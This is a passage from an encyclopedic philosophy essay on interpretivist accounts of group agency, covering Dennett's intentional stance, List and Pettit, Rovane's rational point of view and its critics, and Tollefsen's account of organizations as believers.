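# Interpretivist accounts of group agency and the group's rational point of view

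## What does it mean to find an agent by interpreting it?

Interpretivists about group agency hold that a company, a court or a committee has beliefs and intentions of its own if an observer can make good sense of its conduct by treating it as a single rational agent. Deborah Tollefsen applies to organizations a theory that Daniel Dennett first developed for people, animals and machines, as do Christian List and Philip Pettit in their joint work. Carol Rovane starts instead from the rational point of view, the standpoint from which an agent deliberates and acts as one. *Hybrid collective intentionality* (Brouwer, Ferrario and Porello 2020) develops a version of interpretivism for groups made up of both people and machines.

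A business reporter can write "the company intends to raise prices" without any reader objecting, and some customers may stock up because of it. The sentence works grammatically like "Maria intends to raise her prices", and both ascribe a propositional attitude, which is a mental state whose content a clause can state, such as believing that it is raining. But Maria has a mind, and it is much less clear what a company has. The philosopher Anthony Quinton argued in 1975 that such talk is metaphor. He held that saying the industrial working class is determined to resist a law is a roundabout way of saying that all or most industrial workers are. By the same reasoning, the sentence about the company is really about some of its managers. On the rival reading, the sentence is literally true and the company is a group agent, meaning a group that has its own beliefs, aims and intentions and acts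 on them, rather than a set of individuals who each act. Philosophers have gradually become more willing to accept that reading, according to Brouwer and colleagues, though they still need to explain what would make the sentence true.

### Aggregate, common and corporate attitudes

Part of the trouble is that people ascribe attitudes to groups in more than one sense. List (2014), in *Three kinds of collective attitudes*, separates aggregate, common and corporate attitudes, and one small committee is enough to show all of them. Suppose three directors set the company's prices. They agree that the company should raise prices if its costs are about to rise and its customers will put up with paying more, and that otherwise it should not. Their opinions follow a pattern that List uses:

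| | Costs will rise | Customers will accept an increase | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

An aggregate attitude is a summary of what the members think under some rule, such as majority opinion. Under majority rule, this committee believes that costs will rise, believes that customers will accept an increase, and disbelieves that both are true. Under a unanimity rule, it believes none of these three propositions. The contradiction in the bottom row is not a problem, since each director is consistent and nobody holds the summary as an opinion. A pollster can compute an aggregate attitude even for people who have never met, such as everyone born in 1990. Markets also produce aggregate attitudes. If a bet that pays one dollar when a candidate wins trades at 50 cents, List interprets the price as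 the market's degree of belief, one half, that she will win. Arbitrage tends to keep such market beliefs coherent with one another, but List treats this coherence as a by-product of the traders' incentives and does not regard the market as an agent.

A common attitude is one that all members hold, that all believe the others hold, and so on. Say all three directors believe that the new price list must go to the printer on Friday, each believes that the other two believe it, each believes that the others believe this of one another, and so on. Each director can then clear Thursday evening and count on finding the others in the office. They will also all turn up without a common attitude if each privately thinks the deadline is absurd but assumes that the others accept it. List suggests that hated regimes can survive because of false attributions of this kind. In both cases, the explanation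 needs no agents other than the individuals.

A corporate attitude is one ascribed to the group itself, as an agent in its own right. Suppose the committee has a standing procedure in which the directors vote on the two factual questions and the committee accepts whatever follows from the results. A majority votes yes on each question, so the committee concludes that both conditions hold and orders the increase, although two of the three directors each think that one of the conditions fails. If the committee then briefs the sales staff, rewrites the budget and turns down a discount scheme that would undo the increase, it is acting on a view that most of its members reject. A different voting rule would not remove the difficulty. List cites a result of his with Pettit that, special cases aside, no rule can guarantee consistent and complete group judgements on connected questions while making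 each judgement depend only on what the members think about that question.

Brouwer and colleagues point out that aggregate and common attitudes arguably just are distributions of attitudes across individuals. An observer who knows what Ana, Ben and Chloe think, including what they think about one another, would then already know their aggregate and common attitudes. Corporate attitudes are harder to explain, because it is not obvious which facts make it true that the committee, or the company behind it, believes or intends anything. Interpretivists look for those facts in the practice of predicting what things will do.

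### The three stances

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes three ways to predict what a system will do. Someone who takes the physical stance finds out what the system is made of and what forces act on it, then applies the laws of physics. A cook who expects a pot to burn does this in a small way. Someone who takes the design stance ignores the materials and assumes that the system will do what its designer meant it to do. Almost anyone can predict this way when an alarm clock will ring, without knowing whether it contains a spring or a battery, but predicting what the clock would do if filled with liquid helium requires the physical stance. Someone who takes the intentional stance predicts a system's behavior by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires.

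The predictor first decides to treat the system as rational. She works out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world, and what it ought to want. She then predicts that it will do what a rational agent with those beliefs and desires would do. Dennett's working rule for beliefs is to credit the system with believing all the truths that matter to its interests and that its experience has made available to it. This attributes slightly too many beliefs to people, since they forget things. It also leaves out false beliefs, which need a separate explanation, for instance that somebody lied or that the light was bad.

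Dennett's best illustration of the intentional stance's predictive power is a telephone call. A bystander hears Mrs Gardner tell her husband that he is early, that it is fine to bring the boss to dinner, and that he should pick up some wine on the way. The bystander predicts that within the hour a car will stop in the drive and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. Making the same prediction from physics would require calculating every turn of the car and every near miss at every junction. The stance is much worse at predicting fine detail, such as the exact words of a politician's speech, though it may show quite reliably which side she will take. An observer who ascribes to the company an intention to raise prices likewise does not expect a clearance sale, though she cannot say by how many cents prices will rise.

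List and Pettit's *Group Agency* (2011) explains the stance with a much simpler system, in an example retold in *Two theories of group agency* (Strohmaier 2019). An observer watches a robot move towards fallen cylinders and stand them up. She ascribes to it a perceptual belief that there are cylinders lying down and a desire that cylinders be upright. So far this only redescribes what she has seen, but it also lets her predict that if she knocks a cylinder over, the robot should come to believe that it is down and put it back up. She knocks one over, and the robot stands it up again. If such predictions keep coming true, and if they explain more than a description without beliefs and desires would, on this view the robot is an agent that has the belief and the desire.

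The test doesn't require a single body. Strohmaier also applies it to a philosophy department's library team. The team sorts books on its shelves, so the observer ascribes to it a desire for well-ordered books and a belief that sorting will achieve this. She takes a book off the shelf, leaves it on a table, and predicts that the team will put it back in the right place. Her prediction doesn't depend on which member does so.

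### Real patterns

A sceptic can grant that this works and still call it a convenient fiction. Engineers talk about what a program is "trying" to do without meaning much by it, and with a little ingenuity the method can be made to work on anything. Dennett's example is the lectern in his lecture room, which could be said to believe that it stands at the centre of the civilized world and to want above all to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will not move. Dennett rules the lectern out because these beliefs and desires were chosen to fit what everybody already knew it would do, so they add nothing to the prediction.

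A weakness of that answer is that whether the stance adds anything seems to depend on how clever the observer is. Dennett considers Robert Nozick's objection that Martians who were good enough physicists could compute human behaviour particle by particle. They would gain no predictions from ascribing beliefs to people, just as engineers gain none from ascribing beliefs to thermostats. Dennett replies that this would not show that people have no beliefs, because the Martians would be missing something that is there. If they watched a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors, they would predict every movement of his fingers but not see that he could have placed the order in indefinitely many other ways, or that a different broker could have placed it, with the same effect on the market. Similarly, any of a dozen employees might put the company's price increase through by memo, by telephone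 or by an edit to a database, and somebody who tracks only the particular keystrokes will not notice what all these routes have in common.

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) uses compression to make "there" more precise. His example is a frame of 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety, where ten black dots alternate with ten white ones to form five black squares. Noise then flips some of the dots at random. Sending the frame dot by dot always takes 900 bits. The alternative is to send "ten black, ten white, and so on, with these exceptions". If this second message is shorter, the pattern is real, whether or not anyone has spotted it. How much shorter it can be depends on the noise. If a fraction *n* of the dots is wrong, an efficient code for the exceptions needs about 900 × H(*n*) bits, where H(*n*) = −*n* log₂ *n* − (1 − *n*) log₂(1 − *n*). That is roughly 73 bits when 1% of the dots are wrong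 and 730 when 25% are. At 50% it is the full 900, and no pattern is left to describe. A pattern can therefore be quite noisy and still be real, which matters for beliefs because nobody behaves with perfect rationality.

His second example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every tick, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three is on, and every other cell is off. That rule is the whole physics of this world. Mathematicians have shown that the grid can in principle hold a universal computer, on the order of 10¹³ cells, and such a computer could play chess. An observer who knew only the rule would have to follow trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of ticks to learn what comes next. An observer who recognised the chess player could work out White's best move and predict that the computer will make it, and she would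 usually be right. Nothing in the grid is hidden from either observer, but the second has a far shorter description of the same cells. Her predictions can fail, because the program may play badly or stray debris may wreck it.

Philosophers dispute how much realism about belief this supports. Dennett calls his position mild realism and places it between Jerry Fodor's view, on which beliefs are real only if a matching pattern of structures exists in the brain, and Richard Rorty's, on which the pattern is only in the eye of the beholder. He sounded less firm in 1987, when he sketched an emerging interpretivist consensus that, strictly speaking, there are no beliefs, only an indispensable way of talking (quoted in Fodor and Lepore, *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*). Millhouse (2021) finds it unclear how far the theory of real patterns commits Dennett to realism, and proposes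 a stricter test, on which a system really instantiates a pattern if a short program can compute the interpretation that finds the pattern in it.

The modest part of the argument may be enough for group agency. An observer can choose whether to take the intentional stance towards a company, but not how well the stance works compared with the alternatives.

### The assumption of rationality

So far the interpreter has assumed that the thing in front of her is rational. The American philosopher Donald Davidson explained why she has little choice. Imagine someone who must make sense of a speaker of a wholly unknown language. She can observe that the speaker assents to a certain sentence whenever it rains, but assent depends on both what the sentence means and what the speaker believes, and she knows neither. If she allows that the speaker might believe anything, she cannot narrow down what the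 sentence means. She can make a start only by supposing that the speaker is mostly right about obvious matters and mostly consistent. She can then conclude that the sentence probably means that it is raining. Philosophers use the name "principle of charity" for the assumption that whoever one interprets is largely rational and largely right. The name is a little misleading, because the interpreter makes the assumption out of necessity, not kindness. Without it she would have no evidence about what anybody thinks.

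In Dennett's version, the interpreter starts by assuming that the agent is perfectly rational, believing everything that follows from its beliefs and never contradicting itself, and then assumes less rationality as the facts require. He guesses that most of a person's beliefs, perhaps more than nine-tenths, are truths of the sort that his working rule would have predicted. Errors make sense against this background of true beliefs. Someone who wrongly thinks there is a snake on the barstool still correctly believes that he is in a bar and that there is a stool a yard away.

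An interpreter who assumes rationality can still fail to find it. She can record each lapse as an exception, but with enough exceptions, treating something as an agent no longer simplifies the description of its behavior. She will be slow to give up on a human being, since people in general are agents and there is a standing presumption that this one is too. List argues that there is no such presumption for groups, and that whoever claims that a group is an agent bears the burden of proof. Local lapses are forgivable in both cases, but a crowd in a stampede makes more sense as many frightened people getting in one another's way than as a very foolish agent.

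Suppose an outsider learns that the pricing committee has affirmed that costs will rise and that customers will accept an increase, but has denied the conjunction. She could ascribe contradictory beliefs to the committee. To be charitable, she should first look for a better reading, such as that the votes are three separate counts of the members' opinions and the committee itself has not made up its mind about anything. If the committee had voted on the factual questions and derived the rest, its statements and later conduct would have fitted together, and she would have had some reason to ascribe a belief to the committee itself.

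### The interpretivist principle

Strohmaier, a critic of interpretivism, gives the most compact statement of it. An entity has a given set of propositional attitudes if and only if an idealised interpreter, working from the intentional stance, would succeed in predicting its behaviour by ascribing those attitudes to it. This imagined interpreter has unlimited reasoning power and all the permitted evidence. For Strohmaier, that evidence covers everything the entity outwardly does and nothing about its inner workings, though not every theory draws the line there. The interpreter is idealised because real observers miss things. A company may intend to raise prices before any outsider has noticed a sign of it, and interpretivists don't want its intentions to depend on who is watching.

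As it stands, the formula counts the lectern as an agent, since an ideal interpreter could predict the lectern perfectly well by ascribing a desire to stay put. The ascription must therefore also predict better than the alternatives do, a condition Strohmaier mentions but leaves out for simplicity. "Better" has to depend on how much behaviour a short description captures, because no ascription could improve the accuracy of an interpreter who had unlimited reasoning power and knew all the physics, as Nozick's Martians do. This need for economy is a good reason to read the principle together with *Real Patterns*.

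The words "if and only if" are crucial here. Interpretivists of the kind that concerns Strohmaier make the constitutive claim that having beliefs and intentions consists in being interpretable in this way. Dennett writes that "all there is to being a true believer" is being reliably predictable by the intentional strategy. This is stronger than the claim, which most people would accept, that interpretation is evidence of agency. An observer might take a company's purposeful conduct as a sign that it has intentions, as a doctor takes a fever as a sign of infection, and still think that the intentions are something further, which she could in principle be wrong about even if her predictions were accurate. Functionalists reject the constitutive claim because they think an entity has beliefs and intentions only if it has internal states that play the right causal roles.

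The constitutive claim reverses the usual direction of evidence, in which behaviour is a clue to what is inside a system. List and Pettit, in a passage that Strohmaier quotes, treat what is inside as at best a clue to how the system will perform in various situations, and hold that the performance should settle which attitudes to ascribe. What is inside still matters, because a system needs a great deal of internal complexity to behave in ways that rule out most rival interpretations. Dennett points out that a bare thermostat has so few links to the world that, wired up differently, it could regulate a water tank or the speed of a train equally well, so there is little reason to say that its states are about heat in particular. If it also had eyes, a knowledge of geography and the job of buying its own fuel, fewer interpretations would fit.

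It also follows that some questions about what an agent thinks have no answer. If two sets of attitudes predict an entity's behaviour equally well, and better than any others, no deeper fact decides between them. One analyst may say that a company intends to raise prices, and another that it intends to protect its margins and regards a price increase as the most likely means. Usually they can find a situation in which the two descriptions predict different behaviour, such as a sudden fall in costs, and ask what the company would do. If the descriptions predict the same behaviour in every situation, an interpretivist will say that both analysts are right and have nothing left to disagree about.

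## What is a rational point of view, and can a group have one?

Carol Rovane bases her theory of agency on the activity of working out what it would be best to do, rather than on predicting behavior from the outside. The directors who set a company's prices engage in this activity when they ask what the company believes about costs and what it wants. A rational point of view, in her sense, consists of a body of thoughts, and she argues that these thoughts can come from many human beings or from only part of one.

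### From persons to group persons

Rovane (1997) set out the theory in *The Bounds of Agency*, a book about personal identity. John Locke had distinguished persons from human beings because he thought one consciousness could in principle move to a different body. His present-day opponents, the animalists, hold that each of us is a human animal and lasts as long as that animal does. Both camps can cite intuitions in their favour. According to Bayne (2000), who reviewed the book, Rovane concludes that appeals to intuition will not settle the dispute. She starts instead from the ethical premise that persons are beings who can engage one another's reasons.

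Someone who wants a neighbour's car moved can call a tow truck, or she can tell him that a lorry is coming and leave him to conclude that he should move it. She treats him as a person only if she tells him, because she is then trying to influence him without hindering his agency. *Why do individuals matter?* (Rovane 2006) gives conversation, argument, criticism, promises and contracts as examples of this kind of influence.

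You can only reason with someone who has reasons of their own. Telling the neighbour about the lorry works because he compares the news with other things he thinks and cares whether they fit. In Rovane's terms, he aims at an all-things-considered judgement about what it would be best to do, given everything he thinks. To reach one, he has to remove contradictions among his beliefs, rank his values, identify his options, and then work out what all of this together implies. An agent has overall rational unity when its beliefs, aims and actions fit together as reason requires. People usually fall short of this, but Rovane requires only that they be committed to achieving it, so that they think they ought to and criticise themselves when they fail. *Rationality and persons* (Rovane 2004) treats this as the single overarching requirement that rationality places on persons.

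The commitment extends only to one's own thoughts. Maria has a contradiction to resolve if she believes both that her costs will rise and that they won't, but she and her accountant can disagree about this without either being irrational. So it matters a great deal which thoughts count as one agent's, and Rovane holds that this depends on what the thinking is for.

Human beings, she argues, start life as "wantons", Harry Frankfurt's term for creatures that act on the desire of the moment. A child who wants to build something or save up for something can't remain a wanton. She has to remember what she did yesterday, ask whether today's impulse would spoil the project, and count on finishing tomorrow. Building and saving up are unifying projects, and they give the child a reason to consider together thoughts that she would otherwise have had one at a time. A career or a family may give someone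 a reason to do this across a whole life, though most projects need much less.

A unifying project need not be tied to one human body. Some projects require several people to deliberate together, and if those people commit to doing so, then on Rovane's view there is one agent, a group person, whose point of view spans them all. Other projects take up only part of a life. Rovane's example is a teenager in New York who lives in a very traditional immigrant home and attends an elite public high school. The girl may reason from one set of considerations at home and from another at school, and Rovane says there may then literally be two agents in one human being.

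Much of this depends on Rovane's claim that wherever there is a commitment to rational unity, there is an individual agent, whether it covers many bodies or only part of one. Many philosophers would accept the converse, that wherever there is a reflective individual agent, there is such a commitment. To anyone who thinks that an agent must also have a soul, say, or belong to a natural kind, Rovane replies that these requirements add nothing. A soul could be an agent only if it was committed to unity among certain thoughts, and it could have that commitment only by having thoughts about which thoughts those were. But then the thoughts, suitably related, seem to be enough without the soul. Her opponents can still insist that thoughts need a thinker. She has not refuted them, but they still have to explain what the thinker contributes.

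Part of the resistance to the idea that a group can have a point of view may come from confusing different kinds of point of view. A human being has a phenomenological point of view, from which she is conscious of things, and a bodily one, from which she perceives and moves. She normally acquires both while growing up, whatever she decides. Christine Korsgaard, whose view of agency is otherwise close to Rovane's, argues that a human being must also unify herself as an agent, because she has only one body to act with. Rovane answers that patients whose surgeons have cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain soon regain normal coordination, and that they make the effort automatically, without considering whether it is worthwhile. Other animals are also well coordinated, without deliberating about what would be best all things considered. Having one body therefore doesn't guarantee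 rational unity, although it may make unity much easier to achieve within one human life than across several.

Bayne doubts the ethical premise. On his reconstruction, Rovane argues that persons are the beings to whom things matter, and that things matter to whatever has a point of view. But being kicked can matter to a dog because it feels the kick, even if the dog has no projects and never deliberates. Rovane would need a further argument for basing ethical standing on reasoning rather than feeling. This gap is serious for a theory of persons, but less so for the account of group agency. A reader who thinks that moral standing depends on feeling can deny that a group is a person in any morally weighty sense and still accept that it has a rational point of view.

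### Which thoughts belong to the department?

Rovane's most detailed example is her own philosophy department at Columbia, which once set out to re-examine its PhD requirements. Some of her colleagues wanted to require two foreign languages and some wanted one. Others wanted a "serious" logic requirement, comprehensive examinations, or one of several versions of a history requirement. Rovane was among those who wanted a dissertation to be the only thing required of every student.

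The department could have voted on each proposal. But people who vote alike on one requirement often do so for different reasons, which will lead them to vote differently on the next, so the results might not form a coherent programme. Voting on complete, coherent packages would prevent that, but it would not give the department a shared reason for each requirement. When a student asked why she had to learn a foreign language, the Director of Graduate Studies could only report that most of the faculty had voted for the package, for various reasons. The pricing committee that votes on two factual questions and accepts what follows is in much the same position. Its verdicts are consistent, but Ana and Ben may have voted yes on costs for unrelated reasons. If one of those reasons turns out to be mistaken, nothing in the committee's record settles whether the committee should change its mind.

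Rovane's alternative is for the members to put everything they consider relevant on the table and work out together what it all implies. On languages, the department had to weigh the following:

- Students should not have to confine their reading and their conversations at conferences to English.
- A certificate in a language is worth little unless the standard is high.
- A high standard takes time away from philosophy.
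- The higher the standard, the fewer languages the department can require.
- Requiring only one language goes against the reason for having a requirement in the first place.

The department's decision also had to be consistent with its other decisions. If a little knowledge of a language was useless, it had to say whether a little knowledge of logic was useless too.

All five considerations belong to the department's point of view, and so does the weighing of them, whichever brain it happens in. Rovane would have set them aside if she had been the department's dictator. In the meeting she helps weigh them, and she claims that this thinking is literally not hers, although her brain is doing it. Her reasons for wanting no requirements also belong to the department's point of view once she has put them forward, but her private verdict does not, because she reached it from a narrower set of considerations.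 Her thoughts about her own research and her family don't belong to it either, since they have no bearing on the PhD.

Pooling considerations is different from agreeing on them beforehand. Rovane illustrates this with the Manhattan Project, where General Groves wanted to keep the teams of scientists apart for security. Robert Oppenheimer insisted that they meet, and told them not to come with conclusions to defend. Some didn't know the others' findings and some disagreed with them, so no scientist working alone would have reasoned from the whole pool. In Rawls's original position, by contrast, everybody reasons identically from the same starting point, so any one person can reason for all. Rovane regards that as at best a limiting case of a group's point of view, because nothing in it distinguishes the group's standpoint from each member's.

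The department also provides a partial answer to another of Bayne's objections. Rovane holds that a thought is mine if I ought to take it into account when I deliberate. Bayne asks which thoughts those are, and suspects that the only available answer is the circular one, "the ones that are mine". The department's case avoids this circularity because the project settles what is relevant and members raise considerations publicly, so an observer can list what the department has to consider without first deciding what it thinks. A single human being deliberates without this public step. Bayne mentions a tune running through someone's head, which has no bearing on any project and so seems to belong to nobody. Rovane's theory therefore has the odd result that it is clearer which thoughts belong to a department than which belong to a person.

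It is less clear how pooling is supposed to end. Two colleagues can agree on all five considerations and still give different weights to the time lost and the languages gained, and a department has to publish its requirements by some date. If it votes, members of the majority may again have different reasons from one another, and the student's question has no single answer. Rovane says that voting would have been outlandish for the Manhattan Project scientists, whose questions needed reasoned answers, but a curriculum may not have a best version for everyone to discover. She offers her account as a standard rather than a realistic model for most political decisions or very large groups, and thinks that the further a group falls short of it, the weaker the grounds for calling the group an agent. Her argument requires only that group agents be possible, even if none has ever existed. In *Why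 do individuals matter?*, she also allows that joint endeavours achieve the unity of a person "in degree". On this view, a company that sets its prices by a mixture of argument, habit and voting might have a modest amount of that unity.

### Effort and will

According to Rovane, a human being is born with a body, a consciousness and a capacity to deliberate, but an agent exists only when somebody exercises that capacity. This is true of the department and of each of its members, which is why she says that there are no natural persons.

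The claim is easier to believe about a stretch of time than about a single moment. Someone who decides to raise her arm can do it at once. But if she decides to give a paper at a conference next January, she has to remember the decision when January comes and treat it as a reason to turn up. Rovane contrasts this with Odysseus, who had himself tied to the mast because he knew he would stop caring about his earlier decision once he heard the Sirens. Most long-term plans involve no such restraint. They work because the planner keeps taking her earlier thoughts into account, though she could stop. Members of a department take one another's thoughts into account in the same way. Unlike a single person, they have to talk to do this, but Rovane sees that as only a difference in method.

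If every agent is a product of effort, it seems that some agent must have existed beforehand to make the effort. Rovane replies that an infant has the capacity before it is an agent, and that a point of view begins with the first acts of taking two considerations together. Similarly, children learn to walk without already being walkers. She goes further and says that the commitment to unity is a feature of the thoughts themselves, which recognise and respond to one another. This is hard to take literally, since recognising things is what agents do. A more modest reading is that one thought can refer to others as belonging with it, as the decision to give a paper refers forward to remembering it in January. This explains how unity continues once it has started, but not why the first step is an act of will rather than just something that happens in a child's head. Rovane has a good case that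 having a human body doesn't guarantee rational unity, but her case that such unity always results from an act of will is weaker.

### Is Rovane an interpretivist?

Gendler (2002), in *Critical study of Carol Rovane's the bounds of agency*, describes the book as largely Davidsonian in spirit, though it mentions Donald Davidson only a few times in passing. She reads it as a transcendental analysis of what must already be in place for there to be persons at all, namely a commitment to agency. Rovane has argued that Davidson's theory of interpretation, contrary to his own assumptions, does not restrict how agents correspond to human beings. Anything whose actions make sense as those of a single rational agent would count as one, including a group or a part of a person. Taken alone, this argument would make her an interpretivist.

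Interpretivists explain agency in terms of interpretability, but Rovane reverses the order of explanation. For her, the commitment to rational unity makes something an agent, and interpreters succeed with it because it has been trying to make its thoughts and actions fit together. The intentional stance works on the robot that stands cylinders upright, but the robot never thinks that it ought to have done better, so it has no rational point of view. The reverse case is someone who sincerely believes that she ought to stop smoking but smokes every day. We could predict her smoking without considering her commitment, but Rovane would still count the commitment as real, as long as the smoker regards each cigarette as a failure.

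This is also why Rovane rejects functionalism about agency. A state's causal role is what it tends to bring about, and she thinks no description of such tendencies can capture what it is to fall short of one's own standards. A functionalist might appeal to second-order desires, which are desires about which desires to have. Rovane replies with an example from her own life. She never wants to go to political rallies, but has sometimes wanted to be a person who does. That second-order desire can look like a commitment that she fails to live up to when she stays at home. But she also thinks that rallies are only one worthwhile form of politics among many, that she has an aversion to crowds, and that it is better, other things being equal, to do worthwhile things to which one has no aversion. Together these imply that she ought to stay at home, and that if she should criticise herself for anything,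 it is for wanting to be different. The example counts against identifying a commitment with any one second-order desire. It leaves open whether a much larger pattern of dispositions, including dispositions to revise and to apologise, could constitute a commitment, and Rovane concedes that the example may not convince everybody.

*A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) makes a related argument against Christian List and Philip Pettit. It proposes that normative principles constitute a group agent, and that this account fits better than their own functional conception with their aim of treating group agents as accountable to others.

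In practice, Rovane and the interpretivists would often look at the same evidence. An interpreter who wants to know whether the department has a view about languages can ask for its reasons, see whether it applies them to logic, and see whether it changes its position when a student points out an inconsistency. Rovane herself sometimes relies on this kind of evidence, as when she says that the teenager's two agents are distinct because each presents a point of view that other people can engage. This brings her close to interpretivism on the question of how many agents there are, though she does not think that agency consists in being interpretable. Tollefsen later uses the notion of a rational point of view in an openly interpretivist way.

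### No natural persons

In 2014 Rovane used her theory to criticize List and Pettit. They are realists about group agents, and hold that the facts about a group agent don't reduce to facts about the psychology of its members. They also call human beings natural persons, who remain individual agents whatever groups they join. Rovane argues that these positions are hard to reconcile. If the department has a point of view of its own, then some of the thinking that goes on in her head during the meeting belongs to it, and the point of view from which she pursues her own projects leaves that thinking out. She calls the result rational fragmentation, and describes the agent who pursues her personal projects as somewhat smaller than a human being. The comparison of size is literal, because an agent, for Rovane, is nothing more than a body of suitably related thoughts and actions, and the department's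 are spread over more space than hers.

Fragmentation can be rational. Rovane may believe that it is better for the department to exist than not, better for it to reason than to vote, and better for it to reason from its own point of view than to take orders from her. She then has good reason to devote part of her thinking to it, even when she expects it to reach a conclusion she would not have reached. She thinks List and Pettit too quickly dismiss Elizabeth Anderson's similar proposal that one human being can have several identities. They called it "little short of comic" that such identities might have autonomous voices within one person.

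An obvious reply is that members can always leave. Some physicists left the Manhattan Project for reasons of conscience, which suggests that their contributions had been their own and that they were responsible for them. Rovane doesn't deny the appeal of this reply, but she thinks relying on members' consciences is a poor way to control groups, because a group usually carries on when its scrupulous members leave. If the group is an agent, its actions don't express any one member's point of view and no member controls them, so blaming members misses the agent that acted. These are reasons to hold groups responsible as well as individuals. They don't settle who the physicists' thoughts belonged to, because a person can be responsible for helping another agent.

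In 2017 Rovane asked more generally whether group agency is a social phenomenon. In her sense, a phenomenon is social if it consists of relations among distinct agents who recognise one another as agents. A debate is social in this sense, unlike one person's silent reasoning. She argues that group agency need not be social, because the department's reasoning can take place within one point of view, its own. She also thinks that group agency typically isn't social. For it to be social, each step in the department's reasoning would also have to be a step that some member takes from her own point of view, and the same relations would have to hold both within one agent and between several.

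Rovane finds only one clear exception, Rousseau's general will. Rousseau's political community exists solely to secure the life and liberty of its citizens, so each citizen can embrace its purpose as a means to her own ends, without any split between her and the community. A department that teaches philosophy because this is worth doing has an end of its own. Its members may approve of that end and help with it without thereby adopting it. Rovane compares them to a parent who has reason to help a child master ballet but no reason to master ballet herself. The comparison seems less apt for a department, since many of its members presumably do want to run a good PhD programme themselves.

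### Do the members survive as agents?

Rovane's argument for fragmentation depends on assuming that a given piece of thinking belongs to only one point of view. Without this assumption, the weighing she does in the meeting could belong both to the department and to her, and she would remain an agent of ordinary human size. She defends the assumption, without proving it, by arguing that it is difficult to describe thoughts as figuring in two lives at once and leaving her opponents to show how it is possible. She admits she may be overreaching when she rules out any middle ground between Rousseau's case and the department's.

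Some of what Rovane says makes the opposing view look fairly natural. Her reasons for letting the department reason in its own way are her own, so she takes part from her own point of view. People also reason from premises they don't accept. A lawyer spends whole days working out what follows from her client's interests without splitting into two agents. Rovane replies that members of a department do more than imagine a standpoint, since their reasoning ends in a real decision by the group. But that shows only that the department decides, and its members could have been thinking as themselves throughout.

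Roelofs (2017), in *Rational Agency without Self-Knowledge*, develops the point with a much more extreme case, adapted from *The Bounds of Agency*. Alfie and Bettie live about a hundred years from now and are "hyper-married". Implants connect their brains, and they no longer think in terms of "I", only "we". They share all their evidence, and the same reasons for action apply to both. Each can directly alter the other's thoughts and move the other's body. When Bettie concludes that they don't need bread, Alfie's reasoning immediately corrects the thought. The corrected conclusion forms in Bettie's brain but sends Alfie's body to the bread aisle, because his body is nearer the shop. The couple is a "seamless" group agent, one that can function without knowing that it has members. Rovane's theory implies that only one agent is left, since there is only one set of thoughts to unify.

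Roelofs replies that a point of view can have smaller points of view as parts. The links between the two brains are probably slower and less reliable than those within each brain. If Alfie's brain favours speed and Bettie's favours certainty, they will sometimes reach different conclusions from the same evidence, and for a while each may struggle to move a body that the other is moving. Such a conflict is easiest to explain by treating each cluster of closely connected thoughts as an agent within the larger one. To answer the worry that a single thought can't have two owners, Roelofs borrows an example in which a horizontal and a vertical sentence cross at a shared printed word, which refers to something different in each. Similarly, "we" could mean "we" for Alfie and "I" for the couple.

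Rovane's defenders can answer that nobody can talk to Alfie without talking to Bettie, so for the purpose of engaging persons there is only one. Roelofs accepts this, but replies that we also use the concept of an agent to explain behaviour, and that agents within agents may be useful there. A deeper difficulty is that Roelofs picks out the clusters by how tightly their contents are connected, whereas Rovane individuates agents by their commitments. Neither Alfie nor Bettie is committed to making the contents of one particular brain fit together, so by Rovane's criterion the couple may well be a single agent. Roelofs has shown that a reasonable alternative criterion gives a different count, and that the tendency in ordinary usage to count only the largest agent is a weak argument against it.

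It is easier to argue that the members of an ordinary department survive. Unlike Alfie and Bettie, they do not share most of their thoughts, and a member who found that the department's policy rested on a claim she believed to be false would probably feel some pressure to object or resign. That suggests a commitment to unity that covers both her work for the department and the rest of her life. Rovane's theory would let her describe the same pressure as a disagreement between two agents, one of which is only part of the woman, but nothing about the case seems to require that description.

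Hedden (2019), in *Rationality and Synchronic Identity*, offers a way to accept both descriptions. He rejects various criteria for when there is one agent at a time and when there are several, and concludes that there are vastly more agents than we might have thought. On such a view, a department, a professor and a smaller agent made up of her private concerns could all exist and overlap. Which of them to accuse of inconsistency would depend on the purpose of the accusation. List and Pettit would then not have to choose between group agents and human ones, but the view creates a problem for Rovane, because if agents are that plentiful, many of them will exist without anybody having made an effort to bring them about.

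## How does Tollefsen carry Dennett's approach from persons to organizations?

Deborah Tollefsen, a philosopher at the University of Memphis, agrees with Rovane that an agent needs a rational point of view, but she starts from the people who try to make sense of the agent. She argues that certain groups are literally agents. She developed this argument in her dissertation, *Interpreting Organizations* (2002), and in two papers from the same year, *Organizations as true believers* and *Collective intentionality and the social sciences*, and returned to it in a book, *Groups as Agents* (2015).

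Tollefsen has in mind organizations such as companies, hospitals and universities, which have a formal structure and ways of making decisions, and which remain the same group when their members change. Theories built for smaller groups fit them badly. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality*, an entry by Tollefsen, describes Margaret Gilbert's view that a group believes something when its members have openly shown that they are willing to commit themselves jointly to believing it "as a body". This suits a reading club, but people also say that IBM believes its profits are down, even though nobody on the assembly line has shown any such willingness. Gilbert can answer that the board of directors has made the commitment and that a convention turns the board's beliefs into the company's. That answer relies mostly on the convention, and it doesn't explain why what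 the convention produces is a belief.

### Starting from the practice

People ascribe attitudes to organizations all the time, often when a lot depends on it. California law requires some products to carry a warning about chemicals "known to the State of California to cause cancer". Historians explain wars by what governments wanted, and prosecutors try to prove what companies knew. Tollefsen asks why this way of talking is so useful.

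One answer is that attributing beliefs and intentions to organizations is a useful fiction. Tollefsen objects in *Shaping the Institutional Mind* (2025) that this only changes the question, since we would then want to know why these particular fictions are useful. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she treats the explanatory power of these attributions as prima facie evidence that they are not simply false, but concedes that false theories can also explain and predict. Ptolemy's astronomy, for example, predicted the positions of the planets fairly well with the earth at the centre. A sceptic therefore has to explain why the attributions are useful, but can do so without accepting that they are true.

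Tollefsen's other argument against the fiction view is that we really do hold tobacco companies responsible for their acts, and that we could not do so unless they had intended those acts. This argument seems weaker, because American courts have long used a doctrine called respondeat superior to attribute to a corporation whatever any one of its employees knows. A court can convict on that basis without deciding whether corporations have minds.

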